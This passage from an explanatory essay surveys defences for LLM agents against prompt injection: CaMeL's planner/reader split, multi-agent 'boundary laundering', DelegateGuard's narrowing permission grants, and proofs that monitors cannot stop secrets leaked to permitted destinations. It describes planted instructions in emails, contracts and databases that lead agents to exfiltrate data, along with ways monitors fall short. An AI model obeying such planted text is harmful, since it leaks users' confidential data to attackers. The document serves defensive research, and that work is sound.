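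*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* makes the general point that an action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who authorised it and for what purpose. A deputy therefore needs a trustworthy record of who is behind each request. Many services cannot provide one because, as Surapani and colleagues note, they can identify only the agent whose credential comes with the call.

### A planner that never reads the email

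Another approach keeps the outsider's text away from the model that decides what to do. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of a user who wants to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

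1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that will fetch the email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, and the planning model never sees what it read.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it.
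5. Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks the tags. If the user already trusts the address, the interpreter sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user.

An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step, because the planning model has already written the program. Willison proposed this separation in 2023, but in his design the hidden text could still make the second model return an attacker's address, and a correct program would then send the reminder to the wrong person. CaMeL added the tags and policies to prevent this.

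CaMeL stands for "capabilities for machine learning", but its capabilities are tags that describe a value and do not themselves give anyone permission to use a resource. The design is closer to the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues studied, and it has a similar weakness when information influences a choice instead of being copied as a value.

*The LLMbda Calculus* gives an example, simplified here, in which a program records that a customer is rich, then changes the record to "not rich" if the customer's secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the record as depending on the balance. A later step can then disclose the record, which reveals that the balance is high. The paper describes a second leak, in which an attacker learns one bit of a secret each time CaMeL blocks a program and tries again.

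### What the separation costs

On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL stops attacks very well but also prevents a lot of useful work. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a test of CaMeL's released code adapted to its own setup. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when no attack was present, while the competing system completed 59. A competitor's adapted test may not show CaMeL at its best, but *The LLMbda Calculus* also found that turning on CaMeL's policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

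Some of CaMeL's drawbacks come from planning before reading. A person who opens an email and finds that Bob has moved the meeting can change the reminder or stop to ask. CaMeL can do so only if its plan already covers that possibility. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that separating planning from reading does not work at all for tasks in which the untrusted material specifies the steps. For example, an agent could not follow the installation instructions in a downloaded file without letting that file direct its actions.

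Somebody also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and the user has to decide cases that a policy cannot settle. Its designers acknowledge, in a passage Willison quotes, that this burdens users and can lead to fatigue. If the second model returns an attacker's address and CaMeL asks the user to approve it, the outcome again depends on whether the user examines the request.

Better planning can reduce these interruptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compared FIDES, another system that tracks where information comes from, with a version that takes the security rules into account when it plans. Across the AgentDojo tasks, human interventions fell from 36.8 to 19.2, while task completion fell only from 75.7% to 73.2%. The study did not measure how well people would decide when the system asked them.

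### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL's designers described a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the protection holds when several agents each use CaMeL. In its example, a user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent reads the applicants' records from a database, and another sends messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address.

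The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the records as untrusted, and neither changed its program. The orchestrator then inserted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as a user's request, so its planning model treated the planted text as a trusted instruction. The model wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the records to the outsider.

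Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another. They prove that it can occur in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if a tool returns untrusted data and agents can use one tool's result in their next request. The invoice example also fails when one agent hands work to another, but the finance agent loses track of what the user permitted, while the messaging agent loses track of where the words came from.

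The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The orchestrator can write "send the attached summary to Julie", but it has to pass the summary separately as a value, and the messaging agent's planning model never reads the summary. The summary keeps its tags throughout.

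Tests of the remedy used five language models. The attack figures below come from 949 attacks on each model in a multi-agent adaptation of AgentDojo, and the figures for the remedy's drawbacks come from a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Fall in tasks completed, all five models | Fall in tasks completed, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
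| None | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0% | About 25 points | About 14 points |

Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL used the boundary between agents. Without protection, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, but they succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against the newer GPT-5.5. Attacks adapted to a particular model may succeed more often than these fixed ones.

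The drawbacks would probably be greater in real use than in the tests, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies. Running it without policies also leaves open the attack in which the second model returns the wrong address. Even with multi-CaMeL, untrusted data can determine which of a program's existing steps run. If the program is written to release a payment when the goods have arrived and hold it otherwise, a false delivery note can still cause it to release the money.

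### Permissions that shrink at every handover

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) controls what an agent may do with data after it has read something harmful. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and one agent, the orchestrator, gives the formatting to a second agent, the worker. A clause hidden in the contract tells the agents to first send the contract's restrictive terms to an outside address.

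When the user starts the task, a trusted program turns the request into a grant that records:

- the agent that holds it;
- the purpose of the task;
- *L*, the kinds of data the agent may handle, which DelegateGuard marks with labels;
- *O*, the operations it may perform, such as reading or sending;
- *S*, the destinations it may send data to;
- *d*, how many further times the permission may pass to another agent;
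- whether anyone has cancelled it.

The orchestrator can create a grant for the worker only if

*L′* ⊆ *L*, *O′* ⊆ *O*, *S′* ⊆ *S* and *d′* < *d*

where the symbols with a prime belong to the worker's grant. The worker's purpose must also fall within the original one. In other words, an agent can remove permissions as it hands on work but cannot add any. The formatting worker may transform the confidential text and send it to the user. It has no permission to contact the outside address, and neither it nor the orchestrator can create one.

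A separate program, the monitor, compares every proposed action with the grant. It also checks that every earlier grant in the chain is still active, so cancelling the user's task cancels the permissions of all the agents working on it. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can otherwise keep running after the agent that started them has shut down.

Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with a plain list of permitted destinations. In five tests an agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in another five it tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. The plain list allowed all ten attempts, and DelegateGuard blocked them. In longer tests with a small language model, attacks caused leaks in 38 of 45 runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 of 45 with it. The agents still completed every legitimate task.

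This protection depends on what the first grant allows. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to it for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked exactly as before. The trusted program that writes the grant can use templates, company rules and the user's confirmation, but DelegateGuard does not work out what a user meant. An administrator who grants access to all 40 volumes because it is quicker has the same problem as one who uses a login that covers them all.

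### A secret sent to a permitted place

All nine remaining leaks came from one kind of task, in which an agent was asked to review code with an undisclosed security flaw and post a comment that outsiders could read. The grant had to permit the comment, so a deceived agent could use it to reveal the flaw.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can prevent such a leak. Let *m* be a message and *x* everything else the monitor considers, including who is sending it, for what purpose, with which labels and to which destination. Write *D*(*x*, *m*) for the monitor's decision. If the monitor ignores both the content and the quantity of what the agent sends, then for any two messages

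*D*(*x*, *m*) = *D*(*x*, *m′*)

Suppose *m* is a harmless comment and *m′* contains the secret. If the monitor permits *m* at a destination that outsiders can observe, it must also permit *m′*. Narrowing the grant further helps only if it removes permission to comment.

As in Gallo's argument about the administrator's login, the check lacks the one fact that matters. Here that fact is in the message, so the obvious response is to read the message. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested a monitor that blocked any text containing the secret. It stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved sending confidential material to people entitled to it. They recommend using both kinds of check, with explicit rules for when confidential information may be sent.

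People face the same limit. A list of approved customers does not stop a clerk from emailing one of them a confidential price. To catch this, someone would have to read the email and know that the price is confidential. A person may know this even if the price isn't labeled confidential, but checking thousands of emails would cause the same fatigue that makes approval prompts unreliable.

### What engineers can control in software

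The most useful difference between a program and a person as deputies is that engineers can keep a persuasive message from reaching the program. In CaMeL, for example, the planning model never reads the outsider's text. An administrator who asks an AI which volume to delete has to read the answer, and any false explanation that comes with it, before acting. Separating the volume's name from the explanation might help, but the administrator would then have less information for judging the request.

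Engineers can also start a new agent for each task with only the permissions that task needs. A company can give an administrator a restricted session, but the administrator usually still has the broader login and may use it when the restricted session blocks their work. When a task ends, software can revoke the task's permissions across a whole chain of agents at once, but people who have already received an instruction may keep acting on it because nobody told them to stop.

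Software can also keep track of where a request came from. Multi-CaMeL carries a value's history from one agent to the next, whereas Gallo's chain of evidence breaks when an administrator reads a name and types it into a command. An organisation could require people to record their sources, but it would have to rely on them to do so accurately.

A program's plan can also be checked before the program acts on it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts CaMeL's programs into a form that software can check along every possible path. For instance, a rule might require an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If any path omits the approval, the software rejects the plan and shows the planning model where the error is. CaMeL alone would detect the missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps after hours of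 work. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans, and it checks only the rules that someone has written.

None of these controls works if an agent can get around them. Tran-Truong and colleagues assume that every tool call, message and new agent passes through their monitor, and they warn that the company must also block direct network connections. Enforcing this is difficult but possible for software running on the company's machines. However, the monitor, like Anthropic's classifier, cannot control an employee who reads an agent's suggestion and carries it out.
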